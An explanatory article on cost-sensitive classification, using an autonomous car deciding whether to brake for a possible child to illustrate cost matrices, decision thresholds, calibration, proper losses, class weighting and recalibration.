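# Weighting errors by their consequences: in a model's training or in the decisions made from its output

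## Unequal errors and the rule for acting on a probability

Cost-sensitive classification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with errors whose consequences differ in severity. A classifier can miss something that is there (a false negative) or report something that is not (a false positive). Missing a tumour is usually far worse than ordering a needless scan, and driving into a child is far worse than braking for a plastic bag. Engineers who build such systems agree that they have to account for this difference, but disagree about whether to do so when training the model, when making decisions from its output, or through a form of training that combines the two.

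Suppose a car's camera picks up a low shape on the road ahead, and the vision model gives it a 0.90 probability of being a bag, 0.07 of being a shadow and 0.03 of being a child. The car can brake or drive on. Braking for a bag or a shadow has a loss of 1, in a unit that covers the jolt, the delay and the risk from the car behind. Failing to brake for a child has a loss of 99, which is surely too low but keeps the arithmetic simple. Braking for a child, or driving on when the shape is a bag or a shadow, has a loss of 0.

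Braking is a mistake with probability 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97, so its expected loss is 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. Driving on is a mistake with probability 0.03, so its expected loss is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97. The car should brake, even though the shape is most likely a bag and 97 in 100 such stops will be unnecessary. A vision system that passes only its most likely label, "bag", to the brakes omits the probability needed to make this decision.

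### The cost matrix

A cost matrix lists the cost of each action under each true state of the world. The car's has two rows and three columns:

| | Bag | Shadow | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The rule for choosing a row works for any number of actions and states. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, sets it out in its general form: for each action, multiply the cost under each state by the probability of that state, add up the products, and take the action with the smallest total. In symbols, for an image x, the best action a is the one that minimises

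Σ P(y | x) · C(a, y), summed over all states y.

Most machine-learning software picks the most likely class. Ferrer shows that this follows from the general rule only when every mistake is equally bad and each class has exactly one matching action.

The available actions often don't correspond one-to-one with the classes. In Ferrer's example, a patient either has a brain tumour or does not, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. The car might also be able to slow down without stopping. Suppose slowing costs 0.3 when the shape is a bag and 20 when it is a child. A driver who knew which it was would never choose to slow down without stopping, since stopping is better for a child and driving on is better for a bag. At a 0.03 chance of a child, however, slowing has an expected cost of 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.89, which is less than the 0.97 for braking. Intermediate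 actions like this are useful only under uncertainty, and choosing them requires the probability of every class.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives conditions for a reasonable cost matrix, which later work has mostly adopted. Whichever class is true, the wrong label must cost more than the right one. If braking for a bag cost less than driving past it, and missing a child still cost more than stopping for one, the car should always brake, whatever its camera detected. *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* (2018) states the same condition for many classes, requiring the correct label in each column to have a strictly lower cost than every other label. Elkan also treats a row as useless if its action costs at least as much as some other action in every state. This test does not rule out slowing down, even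 though slowing down is not the lowest-cost action in any column.

Elkan also insists that all the entries be measured from the same baseline. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a matrix in which lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and either correct decision costs 0. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal ought to be equal. Elkan compares two groups of four customers. In one group, each customer falls in a different cell of the matrix, and the bank ends up 4 poorer. In the other, all four borrow and repay, and the bank ends up 4 richer. The bank's results for the two groups therefore differ by 8, but the total costs given by the matrix differ by only 6.

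This mistake doesn't affect decisions. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that adding a constant to a whole column never changes the best action, because it changes every action's expected cost by the same amount. Subtracting 1 from the "would have repaid" column makes the German matrix coherent, with refusal at 0 throughout and a good loan at −1. Under both versions, refusal is the better choice once the chance of default passes one in six. The same objection applies to the car's matrix, since braking jolts the passengers even when a child is there. Adding 1 to the child column makes the expected costs 1.00 and 3.00, and braking is still better by 2.00. The baseline does matter when someone adds up the costs over a year and compares the total with a budget.

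### One threshold

With two states and two actions the rule shrinks to a single comparison. Group the bag and the shadow together as "no child", and let p be the probability of a child. Write FP for the cost of a false positive and FN for the cost of a false negative. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × FP, and driving on has an expected cost of p × FN. The car should therefore brake when

(1 − p) × FP ≤ p × FN.

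Moving the terms in p to one side gives FP ≤ p × (FP + FN), and so

p ≥ FP / (FP + FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. For the car, it is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The probability for the shape on the road is 0.03, three times the threshold.

If correct decisions also carry costs, FP becomes the extra cost of a false alarm over correctly driving on, and FN the extra cost of a miss over correctly braking. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, apart from a change of scale and a constant, the expected cost of any two-class classifier depends on the four entries in the matrix only through the threshold. The cost ratio, FN divided by FP, determines the threshold. A ratio of 1 gives the familiar threshold of 0.5, a ratio of 9 gives 0.1, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.001.

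It is also easy to work out how many false alarms a threshold allows, which is a good way to check whether somebody means the weights they have written down. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, note that a doctor who treats patients at a 10 percent risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A car with a threshold of 0.01 may stop needlessly up to 99 times for each time it stops for a child. Anyone who finds that excessive thinks either that a needless stop should have a weight above 1 or that a missed child should have a weight below 99.

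The consequences of an error can differ from case to case, and the threshold changes with them. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4 percent. Most payments that the bank refuses near those thresholds are legitimate. For a car, the threshold depends on speed in the same way that the bank's depends on the size of the payment.

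### Calibration and discrimination

The threshold rule uses the model's probability as given, so that probability needs to be accurate. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, among all the shapes to which it gives a 0.03 chance of being a child, 3 in 100 are children. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of rain forecasts from 1920 in which 15 forecasts gave a chance of between 40 and 49 percent. It rained after 8 of them, or 53 percent, so as a group these forecasts were slightly low, which no single forecast could have shown.

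With more than two classes, "calibration" has several meanings, and one of them is dangerous here. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that some researchers check only "confidence calibration", which looks at the probability of the most likely class and ignores the rest. For the shape on the road, that check would cover the 0.90 for "bag" but not the 0.03 for "child", which is the only figure needed to decide whether to brake.

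A model can be calibrated and still not be useful. If 1 percent of all shapes are children, a model that outputs 0.01 for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a child from a bag. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank true cases above false ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a forecaster who predicts the average climate every day.

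The usual way to show discrimination is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection. Each threshold produces one pair of error rates, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 moves the operating point along a curve that plots the share of children the car brakes for against the share of harmless shapes it brakes for. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe how to read the graph's corners and diagonal. In this example, the bottom left corner represents a car that never brakes, the top right a car that always brakes, the top left perfect discrimination, and the diagonal random guessing. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen child gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless shape. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

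A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on order. If a fault divides every child probability by ten, each child that outscored a bag still outscores it, so the AUROC doesn't change. *proxymate* (2026) proves this for any strictly increasing distortion of the scores. But a shape that scored 0.03 now scores 0.003, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the car drives on. Flores and colleagues therefore describe AUROC as the performance of an ideally calibrated version of the model, which may not be the version in the car. The same proof shows that recalibration, the correction of a finished model's probabilities with held-out data, can't make the model better at ranking children above bags if the correction is strictly increasing. That requires better data, better features or a different model.

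Better models do not always give better probabilities. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent design, classified 86.2 percent of the images correctly, against 81.8 percent for the older Vision Transformer. But the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.094 for ConvNeXt and 0.038 for the older model. ConvNeXt and the other recent models tended to be underconfident, whereas earlier networks had usually been overconfident. The comparison concerned accuracy rather than ranking, and did not involve driving, but it is a reason not to infer one quality of a model from another.

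### Proper losses

A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce a training loss, a penalty that compares its output with the right answer. The loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. The standard example is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever turned out to be the case. If the true probability of a child is q and the model reports s, the expected loss is

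−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to s is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = q, so every other report gives a higher expected loss. When q is 0.03, reporting 0.03 gives an expected loss of 0.135, reporting 0.003 gives 0.177, and reporting 0.30 gives 0.382.

Understating the danger tenfold adds only 0.04 to the log loss, but it makes the car drive on and raises the expected cost on the road from 0.97 to 2.97. Overstating it tenfold adds about 0.25 to the log loss but doesn't change the expected cost, because the car brakes either way. This mismatch arises because the car has just one operating point, while log loss, as Ferrer explains, amounts to a weighted sum of the decision costs at all possible operating points. Much of the disagreement between the rival views is about whether covering every threshold is useful or wasteful.

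Proper losses depend on both calibration and discrimination. Silva Filho and colleagues show how to split a proper loss into a calibration loss, which a suitable correction could remove, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases from different classes. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge classifiers by proper losses. At the three machine-learning conferences they reviewed, most evaluations used a fixed threshold or covered only the top-ranked cases.

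### Costs are not frequencies

Discussions of unequal costs tend to run them together with unequal class frequencies, known as class imbalance. The confusion has a respectable source. The average cost of an operating point is

P(child) × (share of children missed) × FN + P(no child) × (share of false alarms) × FP,

and in each term the frequency and the cost appear only as a product. Ling and Sheng observe that doubling the frequency of positive cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. Provost and Fawcett work through a case with five negatives for every positive. At equal costs, a rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate pays for itself only if it catches five more points of the positives. When a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, a fifth of a point is enough.

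For a single decision, frequency affects the probability and costs affect the threshold. A calibrated probability already accounts for frequency, since the 0.03 is low partly because shapes on the road are rarely children, but it does not account for costs. If children are 1 percent of such shapes in the training data and 4 percent outside a school, and look the same in both places, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by about 4.1. The probability rises from 0.03 to 0.11, and the threshold stays at 0.01. If the car is instead moving at walking pace in a car park, where failing to brake might cost 9, the probability stays at 0.03 and the threshold rises to 0.1, so the car should not brake.

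SLDS-LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, describes a common heuristic that sets the cost of missing a rare case to the number of common cases divided by the number of rare ones. This bases the cost on the make-up of the dataset rather than on a judgement about harm. If the developers collected twice as many pictures of children, the heuristic would halve the cost assigned to hitting one. A reader also can't tell from the weight alone whether it was chosen to reflect harm or rarity. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies chest X-ray models with a 99-to-1 weight on pneumonia, and notes that the weight could be justified either because a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm or because pneumonia makes up about 1 percent of the images.

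Imbalance alone may need no remedy. If all errors are equally serious and only 1 percent of shapes are children, a classifier that always answers "no child" is right 99 percent of the time, and Ling and Sheng say this is often the right thing to do. That answer is unacceptable because missing a child is worse than a false alarm. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the usual remedy, rebalancing the training data, on records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant. The AUROC was about 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, but the rebalanced models put the odds of cancer roughly four times too high. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model trained on the untouched data caught only 31 percent of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, brought it level with the rebalanced models, which caught around 70 percent.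 These were small regression models with three predictors, so the result may not hold for a deep network that reads camera images.

### Three places for the costs

Between the camera and the brakes, the 99 can enter at three points.

Developers can weight errors by their consequences in the training loss, so that errors on children count for more while the model learns. This approach is popular among engineers who work on pedestrian safety. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) weights pedestrians by the danger they are in, and *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) adds weight to large errors in a pedestrian's predicted path.

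They can train the model with a proper loss and no cost weights, then apply the 99 in the decision rule. Elkan recommended this in 2001, and Autor and colleagues now argue for it from experiments on deep networks.

Or they can train the perception model against the downstream controller, so that each error is weighted by what the car does as a result. Researchers who treat perception and planning as a single system prefer this approach.

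## The case for weighting the training loss

Engineers who put costs into the training loss point out that a model has limited parameters and training examples, so some of its probabilities will be wrong, and the loss influences which ones. A car that brakes when the chance of a child in its path exceeds 1 percent will brake at both 40 percent and 80 percent, yet log loss still rewards the model for telling those two cases apart. Advocates of weighting would rather use that capacity to separate 0.5 percent from 2 percent, because the car should brake only in the second case.

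Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, illustrate the argument with an artificial dataset that Hand and Vinciotti designed in 2003. Each of 4,000 points lies in a square, and its probability of being positive depends only on its direction from one corner, rising steadily from 0 along the bottom edge to 1 along the left edge. The line where the probability is 0.3 therefore leaves the corner at 27 degrees, and the line for 0.5 at 45 degrees. Logistic regression on the two coordinates can only draw parallel lines for different thresholds. When Buja and colleagues trained it with log loss, its line for 0.3 was roughly parallel to the 45-degree line, a compromise among all the thresholds. When they used a loss concentrated around 0.3, the same kind of model came close to the correct line.

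*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows more generally that applying a threshold to an ordinary fit becomes optimal as the data grow, provided the model can represent the true probabilities. If the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent them with any amount of data, thresholding is suboptimal and the best fit changes with the cost ratio. The paper argues for weighting the log loss based on this result and on experiments with several real datasets.

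The other argument concerns systems that output a label without a probability, such as a supplier's camera that sends only the word "bag" to the brakes. Some learning methods don't produce a usable probability. Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, point out that AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote, produces scores that need correcting before they can be used as probabilities. Support vector machines are trained to predict the label directly. Elkan describes a worse problem with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. When one class is rare, C4.5 often prunes its tree to a single node, so every shape gets the answer "no child" and the same probability, and no threshold can separate the children from the bags. A version that accepts weights can prune by the total weight of the errors rather than their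 number, which makes it more likely to keep the branches that pick out children.

### Class weights

The most direct method multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its true class. Petrides and Verbeke credit Ting with first setting those weights explicitly from the costs. Each positive example gets the cost of a false negative, and each negative example gets the cost of a false positive. For the car, children have a weight of 99, and bags and shadows a weight of 1. If y is 1 for a child and 0 otherwise, and the model outputs s, the weighted log loss for one image is

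−99 y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s).

A neural network usually computes the log-odds that an image shows a child, ln(s / (1 − s)), and then converts them to s. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is the example's weight times (s − y), which measures how hard that image pushes the output up or down. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 children and 99,000 harmless shapes, and the untrained model outputs 0.5 for every image. Without weights, the harmless shapes together push the output down 99 times as hard as the children push it up. With weights, the two pushes are equal, so the model can reduce its loss only by finding features that separate the groups.

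### What a weighted model outputs

If the true probability of a child is q, the expected weighted loss is

−99q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s).

Setting its slope to zero gives 99q / s = (1 − q) / (1 − s), and so

s = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

For the shape on the road, q is 0.03 and the ideal output is 2.97 / (2.97 + 0.97), or about 0.75. Here 2.97 is the expected harm from driving on and 0.97 is the expected harm from braking. The weighted output is the share of the total that comes from driving on, so it passes 0.5 exactly when braking has less expected harm.

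| True probability of a child | Ideal output at weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

For every image, the weight multiplies the odds that it shows a child by 99. An ideal model could do this by adding ln 99, about 4.6, to all its log-odds, which would leave its ranking of the images unchanged.

The same derivation works for any number of classes. With weights w and true probabilities q, the ideal output for class y is

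s_y = w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k, summed over all classes k.

The shape on the road now gets a probability of 0.75 for "child", 0.23 for "bag" and 0.02 for "shadow". A camera that outputs only its most likely label therefore outputs "child", and the car brakes.

These outputs are no longer calibrated probabilities, but anyone who knows the weights can undo them in an ideal model by dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two classes and the car's weights, the inverse is

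q = s / (s + 99(1 − s)),

which turns 0.84 back into 0.05. An ideal learner therefore leads to the same decisions whether its developers weight the loss and cut at 0.5, or leave the loss alone and cut at 0.01. Any advantage of weighting has to come from learners that fall short of the ideal.

A team that does both counts the costs twice. Cutting the weighted output at 0.01 is equivalent to cutting the true probability at about 0.0001, which would be right if a missed child were 9,801 times as bad as a needless stop. *StateComp (2026)*, which deals with when an AI agent should compress the history of a long task, gives the threshold that fits any combination of weights and costs. If w₁ is the weight on positive examples and w₀ the weight on negative ones, the correct cut on the weighted output is

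w₁FP / (w₁FP + w₀FN).

A developer who prefers a lower weight of 10 on children can train with it and then set the decision threshold at 10 / (10 + 99), or about 0.09.

With more than two classes, one weight per class can't always reproduce the cost matrix. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency (2025)* explains that the matrix has an entry for every pair of action and outcome, so a developer has to compress each column into a single number. Suppose a shape has a 0.497 chance of being a bag, the same chance of being a shadow, and a 0.006 chance of being a child. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.59 and braking 0.99, so the car should drive on. But a weight of 99 on the child class raises its score to 0.594, higher than the bag's or the shadow's, so the label becomes "child". The class weights penalise confusing a bag with a shadow,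 which is harmless on the road. Merging the two harmless classes before training would fix this example, but class weights still couldn't represent an action such as slowing down.

### Weights for individual examples

Costs can also vary within a class. *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) takes an example from a 1998 competition to decide whom a charity should ask for money. A letter cost $0.32, so writing to someone who gives nothing loses $0.32, while failing to write to someone who would have given $20 loses $19.68. Each person in the training data therefore gets a weight equal to the difference between their donation and $0.32.

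An ideal model trained with these weights recommends a letter exactly when the expected donation is above 32 cents. It would recommend writing to someone with a 5 percent chance of giving $10, since the expected donation is 50 cents. A developer applying the costs after training would have to predict how much each person gives as well as whether they give, so weighting saves a step. In driving, the same method lets developers give a child in the car's path more weight than a child behind a fence.

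### Changing the training data

Some learning programs don't accept weights, but developers can get a similar effect by changing how often each class appears in the training data. Elkan proved how far to change it. If the program cuts at a probability of p₀ and the costs call for a cut at p*, the number of negative examples should be multiplied by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

For the car, p* is 0.01 and p₀ is 0.5, so the factor is 1/99. The developers keep 1,000 out of 99,000 harmless shapes. This works because, by Bayes' rule, discarding harmless shapes at random multiplies the odds of a child by 99 for every kind of image, which raises a true probability of 0.01 to 0.5.

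The developers must not choose which pictures to discard based on what the shapes look like. If they threw out mostly night-time pictures of bags, the model would learn a false connection between darkness and children. Elkan warns that deleting examples systematically carries this risk, although it can also make the result less variable.

The alternative is to keep all the harmless shapes and include 99 copies of each picture of a child. Petrides and Verbeke note that undersampling shortens training but may lose useful data, while oversampling keeps all the data but takes longer and risks overfitting to the duplicates. One way to avoid duplicates is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, which takes a positive record, finds its nearest neighbours among the other positives, and creates new records between it and them. This suits tables of measurements better than photographs,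 since a blend of two pictures of children rarely looks like a child.

Sampling can also account for errors whose severity varies from example to example. The developer draws examples at random and keeps each one with a probability proportional to how severe an error on it would be.

Elkan was unenthusiastic about using the theorem. He argued that changing the balance of the data has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

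### Relabelling with MetaCost

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, changes the labels instead. Tian and Zhang summarise the steps in *THORS* (2018). The developer draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and trains a classifier on each. The developer then uses the classifiers' votes to estimate the class probabilities for each training example, replaces each label with the one that has the lowest expected cost, and trains a final classifier on the relabelled data. If the votes give a picture of a bag a 0.03 probability of showing a child, its label becomes "child".

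Because the relabelling step uses the full cost matrix, MetaCost avoids the error that class weights make on the shape split between "bag" and "shadow". According to Waikato's *Metacost*, the documentation for one implementation, the results should be similar to those of averaging the classifiers and applying the cost rule to their output. But MetaCost produces a single model, which is faster and may be easier to interpret. However, images with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.90 both get the label "child" before the final training, so nobody can recover the original probabilities from the finished model.

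### Surrogate losses

Developers usually can't train a model directly on the harm its decisions cause. That harm changes only when the model's output crosses the decision threshold, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. Developers instead use a surrogate loss that changes smoothly enough to minimise and still leads to good decisions. Weighted log loss is one surrogate, and the weighted hinge loss, which cost-sensitive support vector machines use, is another. If the model outputs a number t, and the car brakes when t is positive, the hinge loss is 99 × max(0, 1 − t) for a child and max(0, 1 + t) for a harmless shape. The ideal output is 1 when the probability of a child is above the threshold and −1 when it is below, so the probability can't be recovered from it.

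Scott proves that minimising these surrogates also minimises the real cost. For the hinge loss, the excess cost of the decisions over the best achievable is never larger than the excess hinge loss. The guarantee for log loss is weaker, since the bound on the excess cost shrinks only with the square root of the excess loss. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, prove that weighted training and thresholding both converge on the best possible performance as the data grow. But these proofs concern models that can approach the best possible decision rule, so they don't show which method is better for a model that can't.

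### Tailored proper losses

A subtler option is to change which thresholds the loss emphasises while keeping it proper, so that the model still does best by reporting the true probability. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, illustrates this with a decision about an umbrella. Alice loses 2 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. On a wet day, she loses 3 more without it than with it. By the threshold rule, she should take it when the chance of rain is above 2/5.

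If this were Alice's only decision, any forecast on the correct side of 2/5 would be equally useful to her. But she may need the forecast for other decisions, with other thresholds, that she can't yet foresee. She can then score it by its average loss over those decisions, weighting each threshold by how likely she is to face it and how much would be at stake. Schervish showed in 1989 that every such average is a proper loss, and that essentially every proper loss is such an average.

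In symbols, let L_c be the cost of acting at threshold c, where a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. A proper loss has the form

L(y, s) = ∫ L_c(y, s) ω(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1,

and the weight function ω sets the emphasis on each threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world (2026)* gives the weight functions of two familiar losses. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between s and y, has a constant weight. Log loss has a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

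Ordinary class weights fit into the same scheme. After converting the weighted model's output back into a probability, the car's weighted log loss becomes a proper loss with

ω(c) = 99 / [c(1 − c)(1 + 98c)].

Compared with plain log loss, class weighting puts 50 times as much emphasis on a threshold of 0.01 and about twice as much on a threshold of 0.5, so it does shift training towards the car's decision. But the largest increase, almost 99-fold, is at thresholds close to zero, which the car doesn't use.

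Buja and colleagues concentrate the emphasis with weight functions shaped like a Beta distribution:

ω(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1),

choosing α and β so that α / (α + β) equals the desired threshold. Setting both to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives squared error. As the two numbers grow in a fixed ratio, the weight closes in on a single threshold.

For the car's threshold of 0.01, α = 1 and β = 99 are convenient. The weight function is then (1 − c)^98, which puts about 91 percent of its total between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.1, or cost ratios of 999 and 9. Multiplying it by 9,900 and integrating gives the loss for an output of s:

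- 99(1 − s)^100 if there is a child;
- 1 − 100(1 − s)^99 + 99(1 − s)^100 if there is not.

A model that outputs 0 when a child is there has a loss of 99, and one that outputs 1 when there is no child has a loss of 1, as in the cost matrix. Unlike class-weighted log loss, this loss doesn't push the ideal output above the true probability. If the true probability is q, the slope of the expected loss at output s is 9,900(1 − s)^98 × (s − q), which changes sign only at s = q, so the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs q.

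The tailored loss also corrects the mismatch between log loss and the consequences of errors on the road. When the true probability is 0.03, understating the danger tenfold adds 1.31 to the tailored loss, while overstating it tenfold adds 0.05. Log loss penalizes the overstatement more than the understatement.

Such a concentrated loss is hard to train with. At an output of 0.5 its slope is smaller than 10^−25, so a model that starts there will barely learn. One way to restore the slope is to add some log loss, which keeps the loss proper because the sum of two proper losses is also proper. Buja and colleagues also prove that, with the usual logistic output, a Beta loss is convex only when α and β both lie between −1 and 0. Without convexity, even a simple model can get stuck at a poor solution. This lack of convexity matters less for deep networks, whose training isn't convex under log loss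 either.

*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds (2026)* proposes an "envelope loss" for developers who have several plausible distributions of thresholds, perhaps for towns, motorways and car parks, but don't know how often each will apply. The loss weights each threshold by the highest density that any of the distributions gives it, scaled to fit a fixed budget, and keeps a minimum weight everywhere. The minimum preserves some reward for accurate probabilities outside the expected range.

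Buja and colleagues compared tailored and ordinary logistic regression on 724 records from a diabetes dataset, using 200 random splits for each method. The tailored model, whose training emphasised thresholds around 0.9, had significantly lower weighted error at 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.9 and slightly higher weighted error at 0.5. Both models were linear, and linear models can't fit the boundaries for every threshold at once. Buja and colleagues expected more flexible models to gain less from tailoring.

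## The case for honest probabilities and a separate decision rule

Supporters of the second approach separate the chance that a shape is a child from the harm of hitting one. A model can learn to estimate the chance from data, but more pictures won't settle how bad the harm is, which is a judgement about consequences. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) recommend methods in which the loss function "can be ignored at the time of learning" and matters only when someone chooses an action. This would be easy with a perfect model, because the true probabilities are enough to make the best possible decision at any cost ratio.

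### One model, three users

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates whether a person has an infectious disease. A mistake matters less if the person is going out for a walk than if they are going to work in a nursing home. Suppose that a needless day at home always costs 1, and that letting an infected person go costs 4 for a walk, 19 for a shared office and 199 for a nursing home. The same estimate then leads to different decisions:

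| | Cost ratio | Threshold | At a probability of 0.03 | At a probability of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4 | 0.20 | Go | Go |
| Shared office | 19 | 0.05 | Go | Stay home |
| Nursing home | 199 | 0.005 | Stay home | Stay home |

If the developers had trained the model with the office's weight of 19 and released only its labels, the model would label the person at 0.03 "not infected", and the nursing home would let them in. If they had released the weighted score, which would ideally be 0.37, the other two users would have to know the weight and undo its effect.

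Costs are also easier to change when they are kept out of training. If the nursing home vaccinates its residents and the harm falls from 199 to 99, its threshold rises to 0.01 and the model doesn't need retraining. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sells one skin-disease model to many hospitals. The hospitals offer different treatments, and each hospital's treatments change over time, so the company can't build the right costs into the model. Keeping costs out of training would also let someone using a language model state them in the prompt, provided the model acts on them.

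A separate decision rule also makes inspection simpler. An auditor can follow up the people who were given a probability of 0.03 and count how many were infected, while the nursing home's managers argue about whether 199 is the right figure.

### Recalibration

Developers first train the model on a proper loss such as log loss, without cost weights. They then recalibrate it on held-out data, because its probabilities usually fit the training examples better than new ones. When data are scarce, they can follow John Platt's proposal to split the data into three parts, train on two and fit the correction on the third, repeat this for each part, and average the three corrected models.

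Platt scaling, which Platt designed to turn the scores of support vector machines into probabilities, fits an S-shaped curve:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b))).

Here s is the model's score, and the developers choose w and b to minimise log loss on the held-out data. For a neural network, s should be the log-odds. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that fitting the curve directly to probabilities can worsen overconfidence and will spoil probabilities that were already calibrated. On log-odds, w = 1 and b = 0 leave the output unchanged, and changing b alone multiplies the odds by a constant. Setting b to ln 10 would correct the fault that turned the child's 0.03 into 0.003, and setting it to −ln 99 would undo class weights of 99 to 1. A variant called beta calibration adds a third parameter, so the correction near 0 can differ from the correction near 1.

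Temperature scaling is the common choice for deep networks with several classes. Such a network computes a number z for each class before converting these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by the same constant t:

p_j = exp(z_j / t) / Σ exp(z_k / t), summed over all classes k.

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With t = 2, the probabilities for the shape on the road change from 0.90 for "bag", 0.07 for "shadow" and 0.03 for "child" to 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. With t = 0.5, the probability of "child" falls to 0.001 and the car drives on. "Bag" is the most likely label in every case, so an accuracy test would not reveal the difference.

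A single temperature can't suit every class. In a three-class test by Silva Filho and colleagues, it improved calibration for two classes where their probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.4, and made it worse elsewhere. The risk for the car is that common classes mostly determine the temperature. Hekler and colleagues found that recent networks are underconfident about their top label, and such a network will tend to get a temperature below 1. When a picture looks like a bag, that temperature lowers the probability of a child, whether or not that probability was too high.

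Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the held-out images by score, and give each a value of 1 if it shows a child and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, merge the two and replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole merged blocks, until the values never fall.

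For seven images with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the result is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. A new image gets its probability from the images with similar scores.

This method can fit any increasing curve, but it needs more data than the other two and no longer distinguishes between images in the same block. It can also output exactly 0, which is below every threshold, so the car would drive on even if hitting a child had a penalty of a million. Silva Filho and colleagues note that developers commonly replace 0 with a small positive number. The car would drive on for every image in the lowest block if that number were 0.001, but brake for all of them if it were 0.02.

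### Calculating the threshold or searching for it

Theoretical thresholding applies the threshold FP / (FP + FN) to calibrated probabilities. Empirical thresholding instead runs the model on cases whose true answers people have checked, adds up the cost at each possible threshold, and picks the cheapest. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 shapes, of which 100 are children:

| Threshold | Children missed | False alarms | Total cost |
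|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 900 | 1,395 |
| 0.003 | 2 | 1,100 | 1,298 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,300 | 1,399 |

The theoretical threshold is 0.01, but a threshold of 0.003 gives a lower total loss. The model's probabilities are too low in this range. Three of the 203 shapes that scored between 0.003 and 0.01 were children, or about 1.5 percent. Searching for the threshold with the lowest loss corrects for this without changing the probabilities.

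It also depends on very few children. If one of those three had scored slightly lower, below 0.003, the cost at 0.003 would have been 1,397, which is 2 more than at 0.01.

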